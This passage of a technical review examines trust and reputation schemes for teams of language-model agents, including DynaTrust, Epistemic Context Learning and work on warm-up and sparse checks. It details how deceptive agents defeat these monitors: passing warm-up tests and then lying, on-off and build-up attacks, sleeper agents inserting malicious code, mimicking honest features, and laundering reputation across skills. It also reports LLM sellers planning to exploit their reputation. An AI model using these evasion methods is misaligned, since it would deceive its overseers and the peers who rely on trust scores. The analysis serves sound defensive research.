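- Under sparse trust, every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the scores after each check.
- The combined scheme sets the starting scores by the warm-up and then adjusts them on a random 20% of the real questions.

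All three schemes therefore use oracle labels, but only on a sample of questions. Once the owner sets the warm-up scores, they become a fixed trust rule, because nothing an agent does later can change them.

The adjustment under sparse trust has three steps:

error = (1 if the agent was right, 0 if wrong) − score

smoothed error = 0.8 × previous smoothed error + 0.2 × error

new score = score + 0.4 × smoothed error, kept between 0 and 1

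The smoothing stops a single unlucky answer from changing a score much, but it also means that a trusted agent's score falls slowly when it starts lying. Suppose an agent with a score of 1 starts getting every question wrong. Its score falls to 0.92 at the first check, then to 0.78, 0.61 and 0.42, and reaches 0 at the seventh. Since the owner checks only one question in five, the score stays above 0.5 for about 20 questions and above 0 for about 35. The rule treats success and failure alike, so an agent that starts at 0.5 also needs seven right answers in a row to reach 1.

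### An attacker that passes the warm-up

The experiments used 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing software tools. One agent in each group was an attacker instructed to be stubborn and persuasive. A static attacker defended wrong answers throughout, including the warm-up. An adaptive attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and defended wrong answers afterwards. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over both benchmarks and all the attacker's positions in the network. The rate counts only questions that every honest agent got right in a run without an attacker.

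| Attacker and scheme | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, no scores | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Static, sparse | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Static, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive, combined | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

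Against the static attacker, warm-up trust lowered the rate for every model. Sparse trust lowered it for four of the five models but raised it from 0.10 to 0.16 for MiniMax. Abedini and colleagues write that the rate fell for all models and do not discuss this exception.

Against the adaptive attacker, frozen scores were worse than no scores for every model. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose from 0.09 to 0.95. The scores alone don't explain such a large rise. If the attacker got all ten warm-up questions right and five honest agents got eight each, its score of 1 would lose a weighted vote to their combined 3.2. The more likely cause is the instruction to follow the highest-ranked agents, which lets a small lead in the scores decide the outcome. Abedini and colleagues did not test a plain weighted vote, which might have limited the damage.

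Random checks after the warm-up undid most of this harm. For GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.15, roughly as expected from the slow fall of the scores. If the attacker had succeeded at the frozen rate for the first 20 of 100 questions and at the static sparse rate for the rest, the average would have been 0.21. The same estimate for GPT-5 mini is 0.18, but the measured rate was 0.35, so those agents apparently kept believing the attacker for longer.

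For GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax, the adaptive attack succeeded more often with scores and random checks combined than with no scores. An owner using these models who expected such an attack would have done better to give the agents no scores.

Sparse trust alone would probably have worked even better, because the warm-up helps against attackers that fail it but gives an attacker that passes a head start. Without a warm-up, the adaptive attacker behaves exactly like the static one, so the static sparse results should apply to it. Those results are at least as good as the combined scheme's for all five models, and much better for GPT-5 mini (0.02 against 0.35).

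Abedini and colleagues assume that the adaptive attacker knows when the owner is asking warm-up questions. They call this the worst case and point out that a real network would not tell the attacker. But the attacker doesn't need to know which questions are tests if the owner always tests newcomers first, because it can behave well for its first few dozen tasks. Mixing test questions in with real work makes this strategy harder, because the attacker has to keep behaving well for as long as it wants to keep its score.

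Random checks leave other weaknesses that the experiments did not cover. The owner scores only the answer an agent gives before the discussion, so peers cannot affect its score. But an attacker could give the right answer first, then say it had changed its mind and argue for a wrong one. Its score would rise while it misled the others. The owner could address this by also scoring what each agent argues for during the discussion.

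An attacker could also lie only on the few questions it cares about. Four in five of those lies would go unchecked. If the owner caught one, a score of 1 would fall to about 0.81 at its lowest, around the usual score of an honest agent that is right 80% of the time. Abedini and colleagues mention attackers that target specific decisions as a harder case for future defences.

The comparison with no scores is also slightly confounded by a difference in the prompts. The prompt without scores included the instruction to "let the most persuasive arguments guide you", which favours an attacker instructed to be persuasive. Some of the improvement against the static attacker may come from replacing that sentence. A run with the scoring instructions and equal, unchanging scores would have separated the effect of the scores from that of the prompt.

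### When a good record is worth spending

A build-up attack needs no malicious owner. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) placed language-model sellers in a simulated market where buyers could judge them only by reputation, without instructing the sellers to cheat. When the researchers probed the sellers' plans, every seller intended to exploit its reputation near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer reduce its future sales. In about 23% of the probes, sellers planned to exploit differences in transaction value, and in 16% they planned to exploit the delay before misconduct affected their score. These figures measure intentions, so actual cheating may have been rarer.

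An agent that expects to keep working can instead use an on-off attack, in which it alternates between attacking and behaving well to restore its score. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) explains why this works. Honest computers sometimes send damaged data because of a bad connection, so most systems tolerate some failures, and an attacker can stay just within the limit.

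An agent gains more from this attack when its score recovers quickly. In a simulation in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), a participant reached a trust value of 0.8165 after five good tasks and then began to give false feedback. Its trust value dropped quickly but recovered to 0.8045 after only four more tasks. When the researchers added a forgetting factor and a circuit-breaker, the breaker tripped at the sixth task and the value rose slowly afterwards.

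In *ReDS* (2012), a reputation system for networks in which computers look up data for one another, an attacker has to pass up chances to attack while it rebuilds its score, and other computers seldom choose it while its score is low. In the paper's analysis, the attacker's chance of being chosen declined until it oscillated around 0.32. This protection works only against an attacker that needs many opportunities. If an agent's goal is to divert one large payment, a low score afterwards doesn't matter to it.

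A system can also react faster by assessing long-term and recent evidence separately. *DART* applies one penalty for an agent's lifetime failure rate and another for abnormal behaviour in its most recent tasks. If an agent fails for the first time after 30 clean tasks, its lifetime failure rate is only 3%, but its rate over the last ten tasks is 10%. In tests with persistent and intermittent malicious agents, the system contained 99.3% of the malicious output.

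No update rule can help if the signal misses the change. If an agent turned malicious but stayed agreeable, a score based only on its manners would not fall, whereas one that also measured accuracy could. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) proposes combining several layers of trust into one score that governs what an agent may do. In the strictest version, the score is only as high as that of the weakest layer, so a high score on one layer cannot make up for a low score on another. Real failures can also stop an attacker. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026), a "sleeper" agent's failures on the target task kept its score too low to win the work.

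### DynaTrust: scores that fall faster than they rise

The usual defence against on-off attacks is to make a score harder to regain than to lose. The 2014 streaming scheme lowered trust more for a batch of bad data than it raised trust for a good batch of the same size. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) gave a bad history more weight than current good behaviour, so only a long honest period could repair the score.

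Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, apply the idea to teams of language-model agents that write software. Every agent starts with a score of 1. The system then checks the instructions that agents send one another:

1. A small language model reads each instruction and lets it through if it is clearly harmless.
2. For any other instruction, the system forms a jury of agents with high scores and relevant roles. Each juror judges whether the instruction is harmful and states its confidence. Its vote counts in proportion to its score multiplied by that confidence.
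3. The verdict decides whether the instruction goes ahead, and it also updates the sender's score.
4. If an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and puts a copy with an empty memory in its place.

The signal comes from other models' verdicts, with no oracle labels. A trusted attacker can therefore also use its score on juries, where it can claim full confidence in false verdicts. Li and colleagues assume that most jurors are honest and acknowledge that colluding agents could clear one another if they dominated a field.

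The score is a beta estimate with unequal steps. Let *a* be the evidence in an agent's favour and *b* the evidence against it. Then

after a safe act: *a* increases by *w*

after an unsafe act: *b* increases by *w* × Ψ

score = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The weight *w* is larger for more critical tasks. The penalty factor Ψ sets how many times more an unsafe act counts than a safe one. If both kinds of act have the same weight, the number of safe acts needed to bring a score of *T* back to its old level after one unsafe act is

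Ψ × *T* / (1 − *T*)

This is Ψ at a score of 0.5 but rises to nine times Ψ at 0.9, because a high score allows little bad evidence.

Li and colleagues do not give a value for Ψ, saying only that it is much greater than 1. They list the settings α = 0.95 and β = 0.25 without explaining them. If these were the starting values of *a* and *b*, every agent would begin at 0.79 rather than the stated 1. The table therefore shows the effect of several possible penalties. The third column gives the largest share of an agent's acts that can be unsafe in the long run before its score settles below 0.3. The last column gives an honest agent's long-run score when the system wrongly counts 2.2% of its acts as unsafe, the average false-alarm rate in the tests.

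| Penalty factor Ψ | Safe acts to offset one unsafe act at a score of 0.9 | Unsafe share an agent can sustain | Score of an honest agent with 2.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 70% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 27 | 44% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 90 | 19% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 900 | 2.3% | 0.31 |

When people update their trust, losses are thought to be three times as large as gains. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) varied the settings of a trust model in 78,125 ways and found that this ratio was typical, within a range of 1 to 9. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, build the three-to-one ratio into a platform for testing learning agents.

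That ratio would be too mild for DynaTrust, because an agent could attack in two of every five acts and stay above the threshold. Li and colleagues mixed five harmless tasks with each attack in their tests. If the auditors caught every attack and all acts counted equally, an agent with that mix would settle below 0.3 only if Ψ were above about 12.

Even with a steep penalty, an attacker can profit from a long record. Suppose Ψ is 10 and the auditors catch every attack. An agent's trust falls below 0.3 at its third attack if it has 10 safe acts on record, at its 24th if it has 100, and at its 234th if it has 1,000. Li and colleagues write that a single malicious act can make trust collapse, but with this penalty that happens only to agents with four or fewer safe acts on record.

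A forgetting factor would fix this, but the published rule has none. If the system multiplied both *a* and *b* by 0.9 before each update, *a* could never exceed 10. Two attacks in a row would then isolate the agent, however long it had behaved well. Two false alarms in a row would also isolate an honest agent.

### How DynaTrust did against fixed defences

The tests combined programming tasks from HumanEval with harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark. Some coding agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then inserted malicious instructions or code. Li and colleagues compared DynaTrust with a fixed rule, zero-trust, that isolates an agent after one failed check. They tested five language models in each of four agent frameworks. The table gives average percentages. Attacks that the underlying model refused by itself, about 7%, do not count as blocked.

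| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | – |
| Zero-trust | 94.8 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| DynaTrust | 92.4 | 84.9 | 2.2 |

The fixed rule blocked 2.4 percentage points more attacks than DynaTrust, but task completion was 18.4 points lower. DynaTrust offers the better trade-off for most work, though an operator might reasonably prefer the fixed rule where a single successful attack could be disastrous. AgentShield, an existing defence that judges each exchange without remembering the agent's past, blocked only 48.7% of attacks.

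To isolate the effect of the scores, Li and colleagues also ran the system without updating them. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, this version blocked about 80% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of harmless tasks. Updating the scores therefore raised the share of attacks blocked by about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by roughly two thirds. Most of the protection came from checking the instructions, which the system does even for agents with high scores.

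Those checks matter because the scores fell slowly overall. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the score dropped sharply at attacks such as those at turns 7 and 34, but partly recovered in between. It didn't fall below 0.3 until turn 69, when it reached 0.226. If the system had used only the score to decide whether to carry out the agent's instructions, it would have carried out the attacker's instructions for most of the run.

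The replacement brought a further risk, because the new copy had a score of about 0.95 within three turns. This is safe if the fault was in the old agent's memory, which the system discards. If the fault is in the model's training, a copy running on the same model would share it, and the system itself would be whitewashing the agent. An outside agent would gain even more from a new name, since newcomers start with full trust. The design is therefore better suited to a closed team, where the operator creates every agent, than to an open market.

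### Honest mistakes and false accusations

The penalty factor applies equally to malicious acts and to honest acts that the jury misjudges. Raising Ψ to 100 would limit an attacker to about one attack in 44 acts, but the trust score of an honest agent with the average false-alarm rate would then settle just above the isolation threshold. With one combination of framework and model, DynaTrust flagged 3.9% of harmless tasks. An honest agent with that rate would settle at a trust score of 0.20, and the system would isolate it.

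The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across agents. An agent that handles security code has more reason to discuss attacks than one that writes documentation, so auditors may flag it more often even if it is equally honest. DynaTrust gives critical tasks more weight, so each false alarm on one would also count for more. An operator could reduce the unfairness by measuring the false-alarm rate for each kind of work and setting the penalty accordingly.

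Steep penalties also let a few false accusations do a lot of harm. With Ψ at 10, one false verdict cancels 90 safe acts by an agent with a score of 0.9. Dishonest jurors could supply such verdicts, or an attacker could trick an honest agent into passing on text that the jury will reject. If these methods raised the honest agent's share of unsafe verdicts from 2.2% to 19%, the system would isolate it. Li and colleagues did not test such attacks.

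Some evidence suggests that false accusations could do serious harm. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated agents that chose partners, used their services and rated them, and found that slander made the system deteriorate sharply rather than gradually. Harsher treatment of suspects would make this worse. Penalising accusers whose charges turn out to be false would not, but it requires a way to establish the truth.

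An agent that nobody uses also cannot repair its reputation. In the same simulation, choosing partners at random or in proportion to their scores exposed nearly all the lying agents, because agents with low scores still received some requests and produced new evidence. Evidence also lost weight over time, so agents under suspicion gradually came back into use. This gives honest agents a second chance, but it also lets malicious agents attack again before the system flags them again.

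Independent checks would make quick punishment safer. In the scheme of Abedini and colleagues, an agent's score depends only on its own first answer and a known correct one, so no peer can lower it by lying. A system could use a jury's verdict to block a suspicious instruction at once, but apply the heavy penalty only after someone with access to the truth had confirmed the verdict. An honest agent that was falsely accused would then lose one task but keep its reputation. This would delay the punishment of real attackers, and in the meantime the system would have to keep checking their instructions or limit the value of the work they receive.

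## Models that judge other agents from their record

Most of the scores described so far come from a formula that needs a good or bad label for each past act. A language model can instead read what an agent did and judge the agent without such labels, as the agents in RepuNet do. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models for this task in *Epistemic Context Learning*.

### A record without marks

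In one set-up, a model gets a question that it may not be able to answer alone. Its input includes its peers' answers to that question and to several earlier ones, without labels showing which earlier answers were right. In one example, four peers gave a date for the first day of spring in the United States. Jack said 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March. If the model can answer this question itself, it can tell that George was right. If he is also right on a few more such questions, the model has reason to follow him on one that it can't answer.

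Zhou and colleagues first gave small models the records of two peers, a new question and the peers' answers to it, all at once. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They then swapped the peers' roles on the new question only, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done far worse. But when Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics, and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. It had learned to compare the new answers and largely ignored the record.

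Their solution splits the work into two steps:

1. The model reads only the earlier questions and answers, and writes a profile of each peer. One such profile lists Tom as right five times out of five and the other three peers as never right.
2. The model reads this profile, the new question and the new answers, and then gives its own answer. It no longer sees the earlier questions.

A persuasive new answer can't affect the profile, because the model writes the profile before seeing it.

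There are two ways to train the model. In one, the only reward is for a correct final answer, and both steps share it. In the other, the model must end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer. It gets a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 for a wrong one, and the final answer has a separate reward. Training therefore uses oracle labels for both the answers and the peers' reliability, but the trained model needs neither. The researchers know the peers' reliability because they built the records.

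With two peers that gave answers but no reasoning, the separate reward raised accuracy from 75.7% to 81.1% on mathematics and from 77.0% to 89.2% on programming. When the model read everything at once, the same reward lowered accuracy on programming from 75.7% to 55.4%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model was using clues in the new answers to guess which peer was reliable, so it could earn the reward without using the record.

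### How much the record helped

The main tests used four peers and five earlier questions. In the adversarial tests, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three always argued for wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of adversarial questions each model answered correctly when it could read the peers' reasoning. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. Zhou and colleagues trained the two smallest models and only prompted the others. The columns with the record use the version that names a peer.

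| Model | MMLU-Pro, alone | MMLU-Pro, peers without record | MMLU-Pro, peers with record | GPQA, alone | GPQA, peers without record | GPQA, peers with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0 | 78.9 | 90.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1 | 71.1 | 82.2 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6 | 81.1 | 92.2 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
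| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 | 87.8 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |

Every model in the table scored higher with the record, but the tests used only 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA. One question is worth 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.5 on GPQA, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that Qwen 3-4B with the record beat Qwen 3-30B, a model about eight times its size, without the record. The smaller model won five of the eight comparisons if it named a peer. The larger model won all eight when it also had the record.

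Training contributed less than the two-step procedure on MMLU-Pro, the easier benchmark, where Qwen 3-4B already reached 90.0% without training by following the two steps. On GPQA, training raised its score from 57.5% to 70.0%.

The gains were also smaller in a more natural version, where the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.8% on MMLU-Pro by itself and 86.7% when given its peers' reasoning and record. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it did not improve because its best peer, Gemini 3 Flash, is a closely related model with much the same knowledge.

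A more basic limit is that the model can mark the old answers only if it can tell which ones were right. In the adversarial version, Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 98.9% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 50.0% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. A weak model is therefore worst at finding a good adviser in the subjects where one would help it most. An operator who knew the correct answers could mark the record instead, but could then also compute a beta reputation score from it. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with a formula of this kind.

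In the adversarial version, the reliable peer was always right and the others were always wrong, so a program that copied the peer the model named as reliable would have been right whenever the model named the correct peer. For Qwen 3-4B on MMLU-Pro, copying would have scored 98.9%, while the model scored 90.0% by reasoning further. On GPQA, copying would have scored 50.0%, and the model scored 70.0%. Further reasoning therefore lowers accuracy when the model has profiled its peers well and recovers some when the profile is poor.

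### Ratings from a prompt alone

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models rate one another without training them for the task. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. The agents then saw everyone's announcements, actions and earnings, and rated each other from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). When planning the next round, each agent saw the ratings it had given.

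Agents in groups that broke more of their announcements tended to rate one another lower. Across the 18 groups in which all five agents ran on the same model (three models in each of six games), the correlation between the share of announcements broken and the average rating was −0.87. At one extreme, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game about shared effort and rated one another 4.99 on average. At the other, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements in a game about a restaurant bill and rated one another 1.07 on average.

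That second group shows that an agent can be helpful without being honest. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But any diner can gain 3.8 more by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which helped everyone and earned them 2.99 each.

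When one GPT-5.2 agent played with four Claude agents, all five ordered the expensive dish almost every time and earned 2.00. As the agents' announcements became more honest, the Claude agents' average rating of the GPT agent rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. An operator choosing a team by these ratings would have preferred this group to the Llama agents, even though the Llama agents earned 50% more.

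The ratings also did little to stop exploitation in mixed groups. The table covers the restaurant game when the single agent announced first.

| Group | Agent | Announcements broken | Average earnings | Rating, rounds 1–5 | Rating, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | Llama | 47% | 0.82 | 2.71 | 2.86 |
| | GPT | 79% | 2.37 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| One Llama, four Claude | Llama | 55% | 0.02 | 2.90 | 2.96 |
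| | Claude | 14% | 2.62 | 2.08 | 3.27 |
| One GPT, four Llama | GPT | 68% | 4.15 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| | Llama | 88% | 2.60 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| One Claude, four Llama | Claude | 55% | 5.99 | 1.86 | 2.95 |
| | Llama | 85% | 1.95 | 1.40 | 1.37 |

In the first group, the GPT agents broke more announcements than the Llama agent, got much lower ratings and earned nearly three times as much. Shi and colleagues say such results occur because Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk. This explanation fits the second group poorly, because the Claude agents there kept most of their promises and still earned far more.

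The earnings suggest a simpler explanation. They imply that the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, while its companions always ordered the expensive one. It kept subsidising the GPT agents even though it rated them below 2. As in the negotiations that Sarker and colleagues studied, a fairly accurate score helped little because the agent had no sensible way to act on it.

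The game also gave diners few ways to act on the ratings, since they couldn't leave the table or exclude anyone. In RepuNet, by contrast, a defector loses its partners. Shi and colleagues ran no version without ratings, so their results don't show whether the ratings changed behaviour.

### A classifier with four features

A small statistical model can also turn behaviour into a score. You, Kuehlkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation*, used one to manage the reserves of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed price called its peg. Their system simulates a market of traders, liquidity providers, arbitrageurs and attackers, and combines the risk signals from all of them. The agents have no lasting identities, so the system judges each one by its last ten steps. It measures four features:

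- *consistency*, the correlation between the agent's stated mood about the market and its trades
- *rationality*, the share of steps in which the agent made a profit or traded in line with its stated mood
- *coordination*, the similarity between its actions and those of the agent most like it
- *destabilisation*, the correlation between its selling and later moves away from the peg.

The score is

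score = σ(1.5 × consistency + 1.5 × rationality − 2 × coordination − destabilisation)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A trader whose features are at the midpoints of the ranges that You and colleagues expect (0.7, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05) scores 0.85. An attacker at the midpoints of its expected ranges (0, 0.35, 0.7 and 0.625) scores 0.18.

You and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression, a method for finding the weights that best separate two labelled groups. They used 500 simulated histories, 60% from benign agents and 40% from attackers. The classifier was right on 87% of held-out histories, compared with the 60% it would get by calling every agent benign.

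The table shows the largest move away from the peg, in percent, after the reserves lose 10% of their value, with the fitted scores and with equal weights.

| Share of attackers | Equal weights | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 9.6 | 6.4 |

The scores helped considerably when attackers were present and did almost no harm when there were none. However, the training labels came from a simulation in which the researchers chose which agents were attackers and had them behave as they thought attackers would. The held-out histories came from the same simulation, so the 87% measures how well the classifier recognises simulated attackers. Real attackers may behave differently, and the system would not learn from them because its weights are fixed after fitting.

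An attacker that knows the features can also imitate an honest agent. Suppose it says it expects the price to fall, and then sells. Its words match its trades, which could raise its consistency to 0.7 and its rationality to 1. If it also varies its timing enough to lower its coordination to 0.2, it scores 0.82, nearly the same as the honest trader, although its destabilisation is still 0.625.

Honest agents can fail the same test in a panic, when many of them sell at once while the price moves away from the peg. If an honest trader's coordination rose to 0.95 and its destabilisation to 0.6, its score would fall from 0.85 to 0.42. The system would then discount the trader's warning during the kind of crisis the reserves exist to withstand.

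You et al. assume that attackers can't see their scores, but an attacker that knows the formula could calculate its own. They acknowledge that an agent that mimics benign behaviour may escape detection and call this a fundamental limitation, but do not report testing it.

### When a trusted peer is wrong

You and colleagues also argue, without running an experiment, that their score counters build-up attacks because it covers only the last ten steps, so old good behaviour soon stops counting. But old bad behaviour disappears just as quickly, so an attacker can clear its record by behaving well for ten steps of a 100-step simulated run.

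In the games of Shi and colleagues, some agents changed their behavior without being told to. When five Claude agents played the restaurant game, they broke all of their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. Their average rating of one another rose more slowly, from 1.00 after the first round to 2.92 after the last. They broke between 12% and 28% of announcements in later rounds, so some caution in rating one another was reasonable.

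Zhou and colleagues tested a sudden change in peers' reliability. In one test, the peer with the best record gave a wrong answer and a peer with a bad record gave the right one. In another, every peer was wrong. The table gives the percentage of GPQA questions that models answered correctly when they saw only their peers' answers. These models followed the two steps and named a peer, but had no special training.

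| Situation | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 77.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| With record, best peer right | 82.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| With record, best peer wrong | 62.5 | 75.0 | 35.0 |
| With record, all peers wrong | 45.0 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| Without record, all peers wrong | 57.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash could answer 90% of these questions alone, but got only 35% right after its trusted peer started giving wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that the models use the record. They are right, but the drop also means that a peer with a good record can lead a capable model to miss questions it could answer correctly alone. Training didn't prevent this. On MMLU-Pro with reasoning visible, the trained Qwen 3-4B fell from 90.0% to 65.6%, below the 70.0% it managed alone.

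Whether the record helps then depends on how often good peers become unreliable. Without the record, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.5% on GPQA when one peer was right, and it should score about the same whichever peer that is. With the record, it scored 97.5% if the best peer stayed reliable and 35.0% if not. The record therefore lowers the model's average accuracy if the best peer becomes unreliable on more than about one question in six. For Qwen 3-4B on MMLU-Pro, the break-even point is nearly one in two.

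Building enough trust for such an attack may take very little work. With only two earlier questions in the record, Qwen 3-4B reached 87.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 90.0% with five. The peers in these records were either always right or always wrong, so a short record was enough to tell them apart. A model that adapts to such clear records may trust a peer too much after two answers that were right by luck or given to gain trust.

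Every training example also included one strong peer, and the model earned its reward by naming that peer, so training never rewarded it for trusting nobody. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding training examples with misleading peers, but have not tried it.

They did test a simpler remedy, in which the model first works out its own answer and then sees it beside those of its peers. When all the peers were wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35.0% to 55.0%, DeepSeek V3.2's from 45.0% to 65.0% and GPT-5-mini's from 72.5% to 80.0%. All three still did worse than when they answered alone, so a model sometimes adopted a wrong answer from a peer with a good record even when it could see its own. When the best peer was right, no model's score fell, and two of the three improved slightly.

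## Reputation carried from one skill to another

An agent's good record can mislead even when the agent hasn't changed, because the record may come from a different kind of work. *ReputationPro* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an online seller with 198 good sales of $1 SIM cards and two sales of $700 phones, both bad. The seller's overall score is still 0.99. The paper proposes computing separate scores for different products, price ranges and periods.

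Language-model agents specialise too. Xia and Wang compared 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. One agent was best at phone tasks, another at Venmo payments and a third at Spotify. A system that ranked agents by a single score would send all three kinds of task to the same agent.

A separate score for each skill avoids this, but each score then rests on only part of the agent's record. An agent that has passed its only two phone tasks may be excellent or just lucky. Xia and Wang studied a compromise, in which the score for one skill also draws on the agent's record in related skills. They found that this can work well but also allows reputation laundering, in which an agent earns a score on one kind of task and has it count toward another.

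### Borrowing evidence

Xia and Wang consider only tasks whose results a program can check, so nobody has to trust a rater. For each agent, they compute

score on skill *k* = sum over all skills *j* of (*W* × *n* × *s*) / sum over all skills *j* of (*W* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks the agent has attempted in skill *j*, and *s* is its average result on them, from 0 to 1. The weight *W* sets how much evidence from skill *j* counts towards the score for skill *k*. Evidence from skill *k* itself always has a weight of 1. Different choices for the other weights give four methods:

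- With no borrowing, all the other weights are 0.
- With full pooling, all the weights are 1, which gives each agent one global score.
- With fixed borrowing, the weight is β, a number from 0 to 1, for skills that the designer has grouped together as related, and 0 for the rest.
- With adaptive borrowing, the weight is β times the correlation between the agents' results on the two skills, or 0 if that correlation is negative.

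Suppose a system must choose one of three agents for a phone task and also has their records on note-taking. If β is 0.1, ten note tasks count as much as one phone task. Agent A's score is (2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.8) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.65.

| Agent | Note tasks passed | Phone tasks passed | Phone score, no borrowing | Phone score, β = 0.1 | Phone score, full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
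| B | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| C | 4 of 20 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

B is the sensible choice because it has passed 18 phone tasks, but only the middle method picks it. Full pooling picks A because of its note-taking, and no borrowing picks C based on only two tasks.

Adaptive borrowing has to learn the correlation from the same sparse records. If the correlation is 0.86 across a large pool of agents, the weight is 0.086 and the scores hardly change. But the estimate from these three agents alone would be −0.94, largely because two of the phone scores are based on two tasks each. The system would then stop borrowing and pick C.

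### When borrowing helps

Xia and Wang measured routing regret, the competence lost by sending a task to the chosen agent instead of the best one, averaged over skills. They simulated 12 agents with four skills in two related groups. When the agents differed widely and had attempted each skill only once, regret was 0.107 with fixed borrowing and 0.176 with no borrowing.

The benefit of borrowing reputation from other skills disappeared as the agents attempted more tasks, because their direct records became reliable. When the agents were similar, one global score was good enough. Borrowing also requires related skills. With unrelated skills, fixed borrowing did worse than the alternative by 0.018, while adaptive borrowing did no harm.

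In a run that varied β, regret fell from 0.160 without borrowing to 0.109 at a β of 0.1, and larger values barely reduced it further. One likely reason is that sparse records leave many agents tied. If several agents have each passed their only phone task, even a tiny β puts those that also passed a related task ahead of the others, and a larger β gives the same order.

### One best agent, the best per skill and an oracle

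The AppWorld comparison shows how much a separate score for each skill could gain on real agents. The 14 agents combined four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with four programs for directing a model's work. Xia and Wang took all the agents' results on the same 168 tasks from the public leaderboard. They treated the main app in each task as its skill, which gave seven skills.

| How the system chooses an agent | Average score | Task success |
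|---|---|---|
| One best agent for everything | 0.743 | 0.488 |
| Best agent for each skill | 0.784 | 0.542 |
| Oracle: best agent for each task | 0.933 | 0.798 |

Of the 168 tasks, the best single agent solved 82, the best agents for each skill together solved 91, and the oracle solved 134. No agent solved the other 34. Choosing by skill therefore gained nine of the 52 additional tasks that a perfect choice would have gained, or about 17%.

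More data on each skill would not close this gap, because the middle row already uses every agent's full record on these tasks. A skill score can only show which agent usually does best at phone tasks, while an oracle label shows which agent succeeds at a particular one. The weighted votes that Rozza and colleagues tested had the same limit, even when the weights came from true labels.

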